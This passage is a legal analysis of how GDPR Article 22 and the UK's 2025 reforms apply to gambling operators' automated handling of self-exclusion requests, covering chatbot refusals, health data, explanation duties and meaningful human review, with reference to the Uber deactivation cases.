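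The distinction matters for self-exclusion because a crude rule can do as much harm as a bad judgement. Revolut's automated reply told Miss H that she had to clear her balance before closing her account. Someone at the bank had set that condition, so the software probably made no decision under the ICO's approach, though it could well have made one under the Working Party's.

A chatbot built on a language model is easier to classify than one that opens the self-exclusion form only when a customer types one of twenty listed phrases. The language model has to infer what the customer wants from her own words, which is analysis of personal information on any view. With the list, a person chose the phrases, so the operator could argue that its software merely applies a rule. If that argument succeeds, British operators face fewer duties when they use cruder software, which may well miss more requests.

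### Is a refused self-exclusion a legal effect?

The Article 29 Working Party says a decision has a legal effect if it affects someone's legal rights, legal status or rights under a contract. Its examples include cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit that the law grants, such as housing benefit. The ICO uses a similar definition and mentions access to public services, benefits and licences.

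A customer could compare self-exclusion to such a benefit, since a refusal withholds something that gambling rules oblige the operator to offer. The comparison is stronger in a country whose statutes give the gambler a right to self-exclude, just as a housing benefit claimant has a personal entitlement. A British licence condition is primarily a duty to the regulator, and the self-exclusion provisions do not expressly give the customer a claim against the operator.

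The case for applying Article 22 is much stronger once a self-exclusion is in place. If self-exclusion is a binding agreement, as Carran describes it, software that ends the exclusion early or reopens the account interferes with the customer's rights under that agreement. Closing a customer's gambling account against their will also has a legal effect, because it ends a contract.

A Dutch case about SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, suggests that courts may read "legal effect" quite narrowly without leaving people unprotected. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report about someone had no legal effect but did significantly affect them. The court did not rule on whether SyRI met the rest of the Article 22 definition. A Dutch operator's notification to the regulator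 about a customer's problem gambling is comparable because it changes no rights by itself but can lead to measures that do. A customer whose self-exclusion request is refused likewise has a stronger argument that the refusal significantly affects them than that it has a legal effect.

### How vulnerability affects significance

The Article 29 Working Party sets a fairly high threshold of "serious impactful effects". A decision can meet it if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or, at worst, exclude people or discriminate against them. Decisions about money and access to health services are among those likely to qualify. Refusing a self-exclusion request leaves someone who may be gambling compulsively free to continue, and they can lose tens of thousands in a single evening, so the refusal should meet the test in most cases.

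The amounts at stake do not always have to be large. In an Austrian case before the CJEU, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken. The dispute was about that explanation, not the size of the effect, so the case only indirectly supports a gambler who has lost little.

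A decision that would be trivial for one person can be significant for someone who is vulnerable. The Working Party's example is someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, signs up and gets deeper into debt. In the October 2017 draft, the adverts were for online gambling, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final example doesn't mention gambling, but the principle is the same.

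Both versions of the example also help answer an objection that operators are likely to raise, that the chatbot did not cause the losses because the customer chose to carry on gambling. The person in the Working Party's example also chose to take the loan, but the Working Party still treated the advertising as capable of having a significant effect. The ombudsman rejected a similar argument from Revolut in Miss H's case, though not under Article 22.

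Some people self-exclude for reasons other than addiction, and a refusal may not harm them. The operator usually can't identify them from a chat message. The ICO recommends applying the safeguards to every such decision unless the organisation is confident that it can tell which people the decision significantly affects. For self-exclusion, applying them to every refusal seems the only workable approach, because the request is a sign that the person may be at risk.

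The same reasoning makes it harder for a recreational gambler to complain of a wrongful block, because losing access to a pastime for a few days is not obviously comparable to losing a job offer. However, the ICO accepts that a fraud-related freeze on a bank account can be significant, and a blocked gambling account becomes more like a frozen bank account if the operator withholds a large balance. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) surveyed European cases and concluded that significance must be assessed case by case, and there is probably no more general answer for gambling blocks.

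### Is a missed request a decision at all?

Suppose the chatbot files the message about the lost rent money as a complaint and replies with an apology. The customer can still gamble, but nobody has refused her anything.

The argument that a chatbot's failure to detect a self-exclusion request is not a decision starts with the ordinary meaning of the word. Davis and Schwemer quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who says that deciding about someone normally involves adopting "a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards that person". Bygrave distinguishes this from stages that prepare a decision, support it or "head off" decision-making. A chatbot that failed to detect the request took no stance on it. At most, it headed off a decision that a member of staff would otherwise have made. The Advocate General in SCHUFA appeared to endorse Bygrave's view.

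A broad reading is also hard to limit. If failing to notice a request counts as a decision, then a spam filter or a crashed server makes a decision about everyone whose message it loses. The safeguards in Article 22 are also designed for decisions that somebody knows about. An operator can't explain a refusal that its records don't show, and the customer can't contest it.

However, the software analysed what she had written, classified her as complaining and treated her accordingly. That fits the ICO's definition of a decision as an outcome reached after analysis that influences what happens next. Davis and Schwemer would count any measure that leads to a particular outcome for an individual as a decision.

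SCHUFA also supports this view. According to Bygrave, a credit score looks like preparation for a decision, yet the CJEU treated it as a decision because it largely determined the result. If preparing a decision can count for that reason, preventing one should count too. Otherwise an operator whose chatbot recognises a request and refuses it would need an exception under Article 22, but an operator whose chatbot is too poor to recognise the request would not. The CJEU rejected the narrow reading in SCHUFA partly because it would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

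A missed request is probably a decision if software analysed the message and assigned it to some other task. If no software analysed it, because it sat in a queue or was lost in an outage, the failure is hardly a decision. Article 22 also fits badly where a chatbot confirms an exclusion that no system has recorded, because the customer got the answer she wanted and the operator then failed to carry it out. The customer would do better to rely on the gambling rules or on the GDPR's general duties of accuracy and fairness.

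The Palmerbet customer's failed register check was an automated conclusion with serious consequences, but it came from a simple comparison of records, so the ICO's approach would probably exclude it from Article 22.

If a missed request is a decision, the dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right of challenge matters most here. In the EU, the operator would be in breach unless an exception covered the decision, whether or not the customer ever found out about it. A right of challenge would not help her until she found out.

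### The four outcomes under Article 22

An open refusal of a valid self-exclusion request is the simplest case, at least if a chatbot interpreted the message and no person intervened. Restrictions that software imposes based on its own inferences about a customer also fit Article 22 well. A system that monitors deposits and late-night play to predict harm or fraud is profiling the customer, and closing the account ends a contract. It is more doubtful that a modest deposit limit qualifies. Article 22 does not cover a restriction if the software only raises an alert and a member of staff genuinely decides what to do about it.

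Whether a refusal based on a false match falls under Article 22 depends on how the software matches records and how much the refusal affects the person. Software that looks for similar names and birth dates assesses how alike two records are, which is some kind of analysis. Software that accepts only an exact match is closer to the ICO's payment-card machine. The effect on a new customer who can't open an account is fairly mild, unless the mistake also gets them recorded as a problem gambler. An existing customer with money in the account has a stronger claim.

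Refusals to end an exclusion early are the weakest candidates for Article 22, because they usually follow from a fixed rule and hold customers to their own earlier choice. A refusal after the term has ended is easier to challenge, because the customer may have a right to return under the terms of the exclusion. Article 22 also covers decisions that grant a customer's request. Software that lifts an exclusion without the required wait can affect someone far more seriously than software that refuses.

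| Outcome | Does Article 22 likely apply? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal of a valid self-exclusion request | Yes | In the UK, whether the software evaluated anything or only applied a fixed rule |
| Missed request that software classified as something else | Probably in the EU, arguably in the UK | Whether failing to recognise a request is a decision |
| Request lost in a queue or outage, or confirmed but never recorded | Probably not | Whether a technical failure can be a decision |
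| Refusal to end an exclusion before its term is over | Usually not | Whether holding customers to their own choice affects them significantly |
| Exclusion wrongly lifted by software | Probably in the EU, less certain in the UK | Whether lifting it under a fixed rule counts as a decision |
| Block after a false register match | Possibly, more likely with loose matching and an existing account | Whether comparing records is an evaluation, and how much the customer loses |
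| Account closed on inferred harm or fraud | Yes, if no person took a meaningful part | Whether staff really decided |
| Deposit limit set on inferred harm | Possibly | Whether the limit is strict enough to have a significant effect |

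## When may software decide alone, and what must the customer then be offered?

In the EU, software may make a decision covered by Article 22 on its own only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Since 5 February 2026, operators in the UK have not had to meet any of these conditions for most such decisions, but they must offer safeguards. Both regimes are stricter about decisions based on health data, which matters here because a gambling problem can be a medical condition.

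No published ruling appears to apply the exceptions to a gambling operator, so operators have to rely on the wording of the exceptions and on cases about credit.

### Is the decision necessary for a contract?

A gambling account is a contract, so many operators will try the contract exception first. They have to show that the contract requires the decision and that the decision must be automated. The Article 29 Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The Working Party did accept that a very large volume of cases can make human handling impractical.

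Refusing a valid self-exclusion request fails at the first step, because nothing in the contract requires the operator to keep a customer gambling after she has asked to be excluded, and its licence normally requires it to exclude her. An operator could reply that the relevant decision is the handling of the request, whatever the result, and that only software can answer within seconds at any hour. This is a good argument for letting software grant requests but a poor one for letting it refuse them, because the software can suspend the account and leave the refusal to a person.

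The exception fits register checks better. An operator that may not accept excluded people has to check for them before it opens an account, and staff could not search a register by hand for every new customer. Volume is a weaker reason to let software decide alone on a loose match, where the name is similar and the birth date is one digit out. There should be few enough of these for staff to examine before the operator turns anyone away.

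For restrictions based on signs of harm, the operator would have to argue that it can only perform the contract within the terms of its licence. That is an argument about legal duties, which the second exception covers. For suspected fraud, the operator has an interest in avoiding losses, but that does not establish necessity. An energy supplier also has an interest in knowing whether a customer will pay, yet PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in the KSV1870 case the authority found a breach of Article 22 in scoring for such a supplier.

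### Does a law authorise it?

The second exception applies only if the law authorises the automated decision and itself lays down suitable measures to protect the person. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law and gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. A statute that requires operators to keep excluded people out does not obviously allow them to do so by software alone.

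Register matches are still the most natural use of this exception. If national rules require operators to query a central register electronically and refuse anyone it returns, the legislature evidently expected software to make the refusal. The safeguards are more likely to be the problem. If the rules give a wrongly matched person no way to challenge the result, the exception fails, even though the operator followed them exactly. The operator can't fix this by voluntarily offering a review, because the safeguards have to be in the law. It would have to rely on the contract exception instead.

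An automated restriction based on signs of harm can also qualify for the exception if the national rules are explicit enough. The British code provision on harm has roughly the right form because it requires automated action and lets customers contest it, although British operators no longer need the exception. A general duty to protect players, with no mention of automation, is much weaker support.

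No comparable authorisation exists in the British and Maltese rules for refusing a valid self-exclusion request.

### Has the customer explicitly consented?

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Explicit consent also needs a clear statement about the specific use of data, so a clause deep in the terms and conditions is not enough. It is hard to imagine a customer validly agreeing in advance to let software refuse her self-exclusion. Consent also does not work for register checks, which the customer isn't free to decline, or for restrictions based on harm, because the customers who most need them are the most likely to withdraw consent.

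Consent does allow software to grant a request on its own. At the confirmation step, the operator could tell the customer that software will exclude her immediately for six months and ask her to agree. If she withdraws her consent a week later in the hope of getting back in, the operator can keep the exclusion in place, because withdrawal does not make the earlier decision unlawful and the self-exclusion agreement still binds her.

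In the EU, therefore, no exception seems to cover a wrongful refusal made by software alone, and a good review afterwards doesn't make it lawful. Like the British penalties, this is a reason to let software grant requests or suspend accounts but leave every refusal to staff. Staff still won't see the requests that the software misses, because it never passes them on.

### What are the safeguards?

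Article 22(3) lists three rights that the operator must provide "at least". The customer can:

- obtain human intervention from the operator
- express their point of view
- contest the decision

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the list applies to decisions based on a contract or on consent. It doesn't apply by default to decisions that a law authorises, where the customer has whatever protection that law provides. Wiggin noticed this gap in the British code. Recital 71 recommends the same three rights for every case, along with specific information and an explanation of the decision, but recitals only guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves.

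An operator has little reason to maintain two procedures. A customer refused by software after a register match can't tell which exception the operator relied on, and sometimes the operator won't be sure either. Offering everyone the same review takes little work if false matches are rare, and if they are common, the operator needs to find out.

### Is an inferred gambling problem health data?

Even if one of the exceptions applies, Article 22(4) prohibits basing the decision on special categories of data, which include health data, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place, even when a law authorises the decision.

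The GDPR defines health data as data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. The World Health Organization classifies gambling disorder as a disorder due to addictive behaviour. If a customer tells a chatbot that a doctor has diagnosed her with gambling disorder, the message is plainly health data. It is less clear whether an operator holds health data when its software infers a gambling problem from deposits and late-night play.

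The CJEU has not decided this point in a gambling case, but it has read the special categories broadly in three other cases. *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, concerned officials' declarations of interests, which a public body published online with the names of their partners. The court held that the published data fell within the special categories because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. *Meta Platforms* (2023) concerned visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects. The court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even without a prescription. The customer might be buying for somebody else, but a certain degree of probability that the medicines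 were for the customer was sufficient.

On this reasoning, software that scores customers for probable gambling disorder produces health data, even if the score is wrong or the operator calls it a "safer gambling tier". An entry on an exclusion register probably qualifies too. Some people self-exclude for reasons other than a disorder, but pharmacy orders count as health data even when the customer may be buying for someone else.

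Betting records are arguably different from medicine orders, because medicines are closely tied to illness, while rich gamblers without a disorder may also bet heavily. If every betting record that might hint at a disorder were health data, operators would need a special justification just to keep accounts. A court could avoid this by distinguishing the betting record from the label that the operator attaches to it. That distinction is harder to defend after *Lindenapotheke*, where the orders themselves counted as health data. Until a court rules, an operator would be unwise to assume that its harm scores fall outside Article 22(4).

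Explicit consent is impractical for restrictions based on harm, so an EU operator whose software blocks customers because it infers a disorder needs a national law that allows this for reasons of substantial public interest. Without such a law, a rule meant to protect people with a health condition can prevent software from stopping their losses. The operator could have a person decide instead, but the Paddy Power Betfair and Petfre cases show what can happen while customers wait. It could also set a spending threshold that applies to everybody. Pausing play after a customer spends a certain amount in one night requires no conclusion about anyone's health, although it will also stop some customers who can afford the loss.

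### What must the operator explain?

An operator that uses solely automated decisions must disclose them in its privacy notice, along with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. A customer can ask for the same information about her own case under Article 15, the right of access. According to Rijo, most people find out about such a decision through an access request.

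In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case mentioned earlier about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the EU settled how much explanation the customer can demand. The credit agency told the customer, known as CK, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the agency had already done enough.

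CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores calculated in the same way over a year. But the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step provides one. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they can't do sensibly without knowing the reasons.

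The words "actually applied" matter for chatbots. If staff ask a language model why it refused an earlier request, it will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the refusal. An operator therefore needs records made at the time of the refusal, including the customer's message, the category the software assigned to it and any rule the software applied.

A company cannot withhold an explanation simply because a trade secret is involved. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when a trade secret was at stake. This matters for operators that close accounts for suspected fraud without giving a reason. National law may limit what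 they can say, for example to protect an investigation, but the limit must be necessary and proportionate.

A company can be fined for failing to explain an automated refusal even if the automation is lawful. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. Its software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not cooperated and worked to improve its process. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way.

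Suppose a logged-in customer types that she can't stop and wants the operator to shut her out until payday. The software refuses because the operator's shortest self-exclusion is six months. An adequate explanation could read:

> At 21:14 on 3 March you asked us in chat to shut you out "until payday" because you could not stop. Our software refused to self-exclude you, and no member of staff took part in the decision. The software used only the words of your message. It treated "until payday" as less than a month, and our shortest self-exclusion is six months. If you had asked for six months or more, or had not mentioned a period, it would have excluded you immediately. You are not currently self-excluded, but we have stopped deposits and bets on your account while we sort this out. You can exclude yourself for six months now by pressing the button below. If you think we misunderstood you,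 you can reply here or call us at any hour. A member of staff will read your message and anything you add, and can change the decision.

The sentence about what would have changed the result is the most useful part of the explanation. It shows the customer that "until payday" affected the result and "can't stop" did not, which is what she would want to contest. A reply that her request "does not meet our safer gambling criteria" would give her nothing to contest. The explanation does not make up for the lack of an exception in the EU, but it makes the mistake quick to correct. It also needs to arrive with the refusal, because an operator that waits for a formal access request normally has a month to answer, and payday will have passed by then.

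### What changed in the UK in February 2026?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A defines which decisions the new rules cover, based on whether a human was meaningfully involved and whether the decision has a significant effect. Article 22B restricts decisions that use special categories of data. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers change parts of the rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

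For most decisions, an operator no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and it must provide all the safeguards in Article 22C. These require it to tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says that a general privacy notice isn't enough. The organisation must explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it and whether it used profiling or another company's data, and should say at the same time how to challenge it. The sample explanation above would probably satisfy most of this. The ICO also says that spot checks by staff do not count as human intervention, because the customer has to be able to start the review.

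An organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. A month is far too long for a customer whose self-exclusion has failed. In such a case, "without undue delay" should mean hours, but the draft does not say so. The operator's gambling licence will often provide a stronger argument for acting quickly.

British operators that restrict customers because of inferred harm must consider Article 22B, which allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The qualifying public interests listed in British data protection law include protecting the finances of adults who are less able to protect themselves because of illness, and the licence condition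 on harm could supply the legal requirement. An automated block therefore looks possible, although nobody seems to have tested this. Like SCHUFA, the three CJEU judgments on inferred data do not bind British courts, so a British court could also decide that a harm score is not health data.

The same Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", but Article 22B bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on it. To block a vulnerable customer, an operator therefore has to use a different basis or involve a person. Operators might miss this restriction because the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* guidance presents the list as giving businesses more confidence to use data for purposes such as safeguarding and crime prevention.

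### Is the British approach better?

The UK government describes the new rules as a "more permissive framework", one of several changes meant to simplify the rules and encourage innovation while keeping standards high. Gambling is a fairly good example of the benefit. An operator that wants software to suspend accounts at night can concentrate on whether the suspension is fair and how customers can challenge it, without first having to argue whether a licence condition counts as express authorisation. The British safeguards also cover decisions that a law authorises, which Article 22(3) does not. British customers should also receive an explanation of their own case without asking for one, whereas in the EU the detailed explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* came from an access request.

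The argument against this is that a prohibition protects people who never complain. EDRi similarly believes that the Commission's proposal for the EU would weaken Article 22 as a structural safeguard. The argument is strong for self-exclusion, because a customer in a gambling crisis is unlikely to use a right of challenge, and the operator earns money as long as she does nothing.

If a missed request counts as a decision, the British operator has broken the rules as well as the EU operator, because it never told the customer about the decision. In both systems, the breach has little practical effect until someone finds the message. To fix it, a British operator can keep the same automated process and add the missing information, while an EU operator has to find an exception or add a person to the process.

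### Will the EU follow?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to reword the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three exceptions applies. It would keep the exceptions, the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the restriction on sensitive data in Article 22(4), making it more modest than the British reform.

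In practice, the proposed change would mainly affect the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would make automated register and identity checks easier to justify, because the operator would no longer have to explain why staff could not do them. EDRi objected that this greatly expands companies' discretion. The change would do little for an operator whose chatbot refuses self-exclusion requests, because the contract does not require such refusals, whether by software or by staff.

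That text, the compromise draft of 20 February 2026, dropped the change, and according to EDRi the presidency also deleted the explanatory recital. The idea partly returned in a revised text of 21 May, in which the Council of the EU included a reworked recital. It describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller" from using software alone. A recital can't change the article, but courts and regulators would probably use it to read "necessary" more broadly.

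Some commentators think such changes achieve little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the authorities that interpreted the GDPR broadly would interpret any new exemptions narrowly, and that the package's main weakness is that it does not address how they enforce the law.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament is divided. The privacy group noyb, which brought the complaint about KSV1870, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection and electronic privacy parts of the package in its *Ranking* (2026). As of early December 2026 the existing Article 22 still applies, so an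 EU operator that automates refusals because it expects a looser rule is taking a risk.

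## What makes a human review meaningful?

A person can check an automated decision before or after it takes effect, and the legal consequences differ. Human involvement means that a person takes part in the decision before it takes effect. Human intervention means that a person reviews a decision that software has already made alone, and the affected person must be able to request this review. In its draft guidance, the ICO warns organisations not to confuse the two.

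Human involvement and human intervention are easy to confuse because the same employee may do both. Suppose a casino's software flags an account for fraud. If an employee examines the evidence and then decides to close the account, that is human involvement. Human intervention occurs when the software closes the account and an employee reviews the case after the customer complains.

### What each kind of review changes

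A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22 and its British replacement. An EU operator then needs no exception, and a British operator doesn't owe the customer the Article 22C safeguards, although the general duties of data protection law still apply. Human intervention is one of the safeguards an operator owes the customer when a decision is solely automated. The decision still counts as solely automated after the intervention, which can't make up for a missing exception.

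The consequences of a poor review also depend on whether it comes before or after the decision. An operator whose reviews on request are superficial has failed to provide one safeguard, whereas one whose staff merely approve whatever the software proposes has been making solely automated decisions without realising it. That operator has probably not looked for an exception permitting such decisions, told customers that software decides or given them a way to contest the result, so it may be breaching several duties.

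The ICO says human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, gave similar advice on software that selects people for public bodies to check. According to the Dutch government's summary of the advice, such software needs no special law if any consequences for the person affected begin only after meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, a gambling operator's software could rank customers by signs of harm so that staff know whom to call first. If the software also stops a customer's deposits, the customer is affected before anyone has reviewed the case.

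Dutch lawyers use one term, *menselijke tussenkomst*, for both kinds of review, and English translations usually render it as "human intervention". In the Dutch authority's 2025 consultation on guidance about it, some respondents asked about reviews after a solely automated decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). Anyone who relies on Dutch guidance or judgments should therefore check which stage each one concerns.

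### What a reviewer needs

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Human involvement doesn't count if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. When the review takes place after the decision, the Working Party also expects the reviewer to consider any additional information from the person affected.

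The ICO's draft of March 2026 has similar criteria in more detail. Some are harder to meet in gambling than they look.

The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. For a refused self-exclusion, this means being able to impose the exclusion, not just recommend it to another department. The Revolut customer who asked for a permanent block in May 2025 reached several people, but none of them could give him one. Under a draft that the Dutch authority published in March 2025, reviewers must also use their power to overrule the software when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

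The ICO recommends giving the reviewer all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used. With a chatbot, the original fact is the customer's message. If the reviewer sees only a summary written by the same language model, a misreading of that message will probably reappear in the summary.

A competent reviewer should understand what the system's output means, where the system tends to fail and what risks it carries, including bias. For self-exclusion, reviewers also need to know how people ask for help when they are distressed or ashamed. General data protection guidance doesn't mention this, but reviewers who don't know it will often agree with a chatbot that fails to recognise such requests.

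In a requested review, the reviewer should consider anything the customer provides to support the challenge. Under the ICO's list for human involvement, the reviewer need only take into account the data and factors behind the decision, so they could count as meaningfully involved without ever hearing from the customer.

The ICO's example of human involvement has the same weakness. A clocking-in system records how many times an employee has been late, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO counts this as meaningful but does not say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. A manager who looks only at the data won't notice if the clock was wrong.

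The Working Party expects controllers to set out in their data protection impact assessment how and at what stage people take part in decisions. The ICO wants a record of what the reviewer did in each case. The case records are much more useful in a dispute, because reviewers may not have followed the procedure described in the assessment.

These criteria do not all have the same force. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. Under the draft, a review "must" be capable of changing the decision, but most of the detailed criteria are worded with "should". An operator that fails to meet one of these "should" criteria is not automatically in breach, but would still need to show that its review was more than a formality.

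The ICO also advises organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the software. A rate of change close to zero also deserves attention, since it may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, rather than accurate software.

### Why spot checks are not enough

Suppose an operator's compliance team reads 2% of the chatbot's refusals every week. The other 98% take effect without anyone reading them, so the checks do not count as human involvement in those decisions. The ICO expects a person to apply its criteria every time the organisation makes a decision about somebody. Even for the 2%, the check comes too late if the customer has already received the refusal.

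The checks also do not count as human intervention, because the customer cannot start one. Sampling is still a good way to find errors that nobody has complained about, but an operator needs individual review as well.

### Is the British guidance final?

As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published a final version of its updated guidance on AI and automated decisions. Its *Technology* list of forthcoming guidance gave winter 2026 as the planned date, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO will withdraw the previous guidance when the update is final, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

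Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the statutory code on AI and automated decisions into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than non-binding guidance. The regulator was still collecting evidence on AI agents in the autumn, partly to inform that code. British operators can use the draft criteria now, but some of the wording is likely to change.

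### What Uber's reviewers did

The best-known court cases on human review concerned drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three linked cases on 4 April 2023. In one, drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud, which had cut off their income from the platform.

Uber said that people made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of the company's operational risk team then dealt with the case. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* reports that the team investigated using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

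In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention" before the decisions. As described, the arrangement looks better than many reviews, because it had a specialist team and either employee could prevent the deactivation.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, quotes its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Turner is not a neutral observer, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, published by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the finding similarly.

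The drivers argued that they could not give their views or contest the decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there was no personal contact with them, and that Uber gave no examples of its reviewers deciding a case after talking to a driver. The two courts seem to have differed mainly over proof. The district court relied on Uber's description of its process, while the appeal judges wanted evidence that the process had made a difference.

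The Working Party's guidelines on human involvement do not require a reviewer to speak to the person before deciding, and the Amsterdam ruling depended on its facts, so a conversation is not always necessary. But it is one of the few parts of a review that can bring in information the software didn't have. A company that never speaks to the person will need another way to show that its reviewers think for themselves.

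Because the human reviews were not meaningful, the deactivations were solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation. Uber could not withhold the relevant information by citing trade secrets. It then failed to comply, and in October 2023 the district court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each day of further delay (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*).

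The Ola case shows that a decision can be solely automated even when the person keeps the account. In 2021 the district court found that some of Ola's decisions about its drivers came under Article 22, in a dispute that included wage penalties. The drivers' lawyer, quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), said that as far as he knew no court had made such a finding about workers before. The drivers won further access to information on appeal.

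A bookmaker that closes accounts for suspected bot betting could easily repeat Uber's mistake. If two analysts look at the same risk score and both click "agree", the second review adds very little. An operator may reasonably worry that a warning would give a real fraudster time to withdraw the money. It could freeze withdrawals first and then ask the customer to explain the betting pattern, although the freeze may itself be a solely automated decision.

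### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber deactivated the accounts this way between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped.

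The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. They also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

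Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently deactivated accounts suspended for this reason without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, and said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

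PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the maximum is 4%. Reuters calls it the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October. As The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports, the company and the regulator disagree about what happened to drivers with low ratings, so the appeal may have to settle the facts as well as the law.

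The fine concerns a different failure from the one in the 2023 judgment, where people looked at the deactivations but had too little influence. In the regulator's case, nobody looked before the driver lost access. The decision therefore offers little guidance on the quality of a review, but it is important for its timing. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." If that view survives the appeal, a company can't defend an automated suspension simply by saying that it was temporary and that a person would have reviewed anything permanent.

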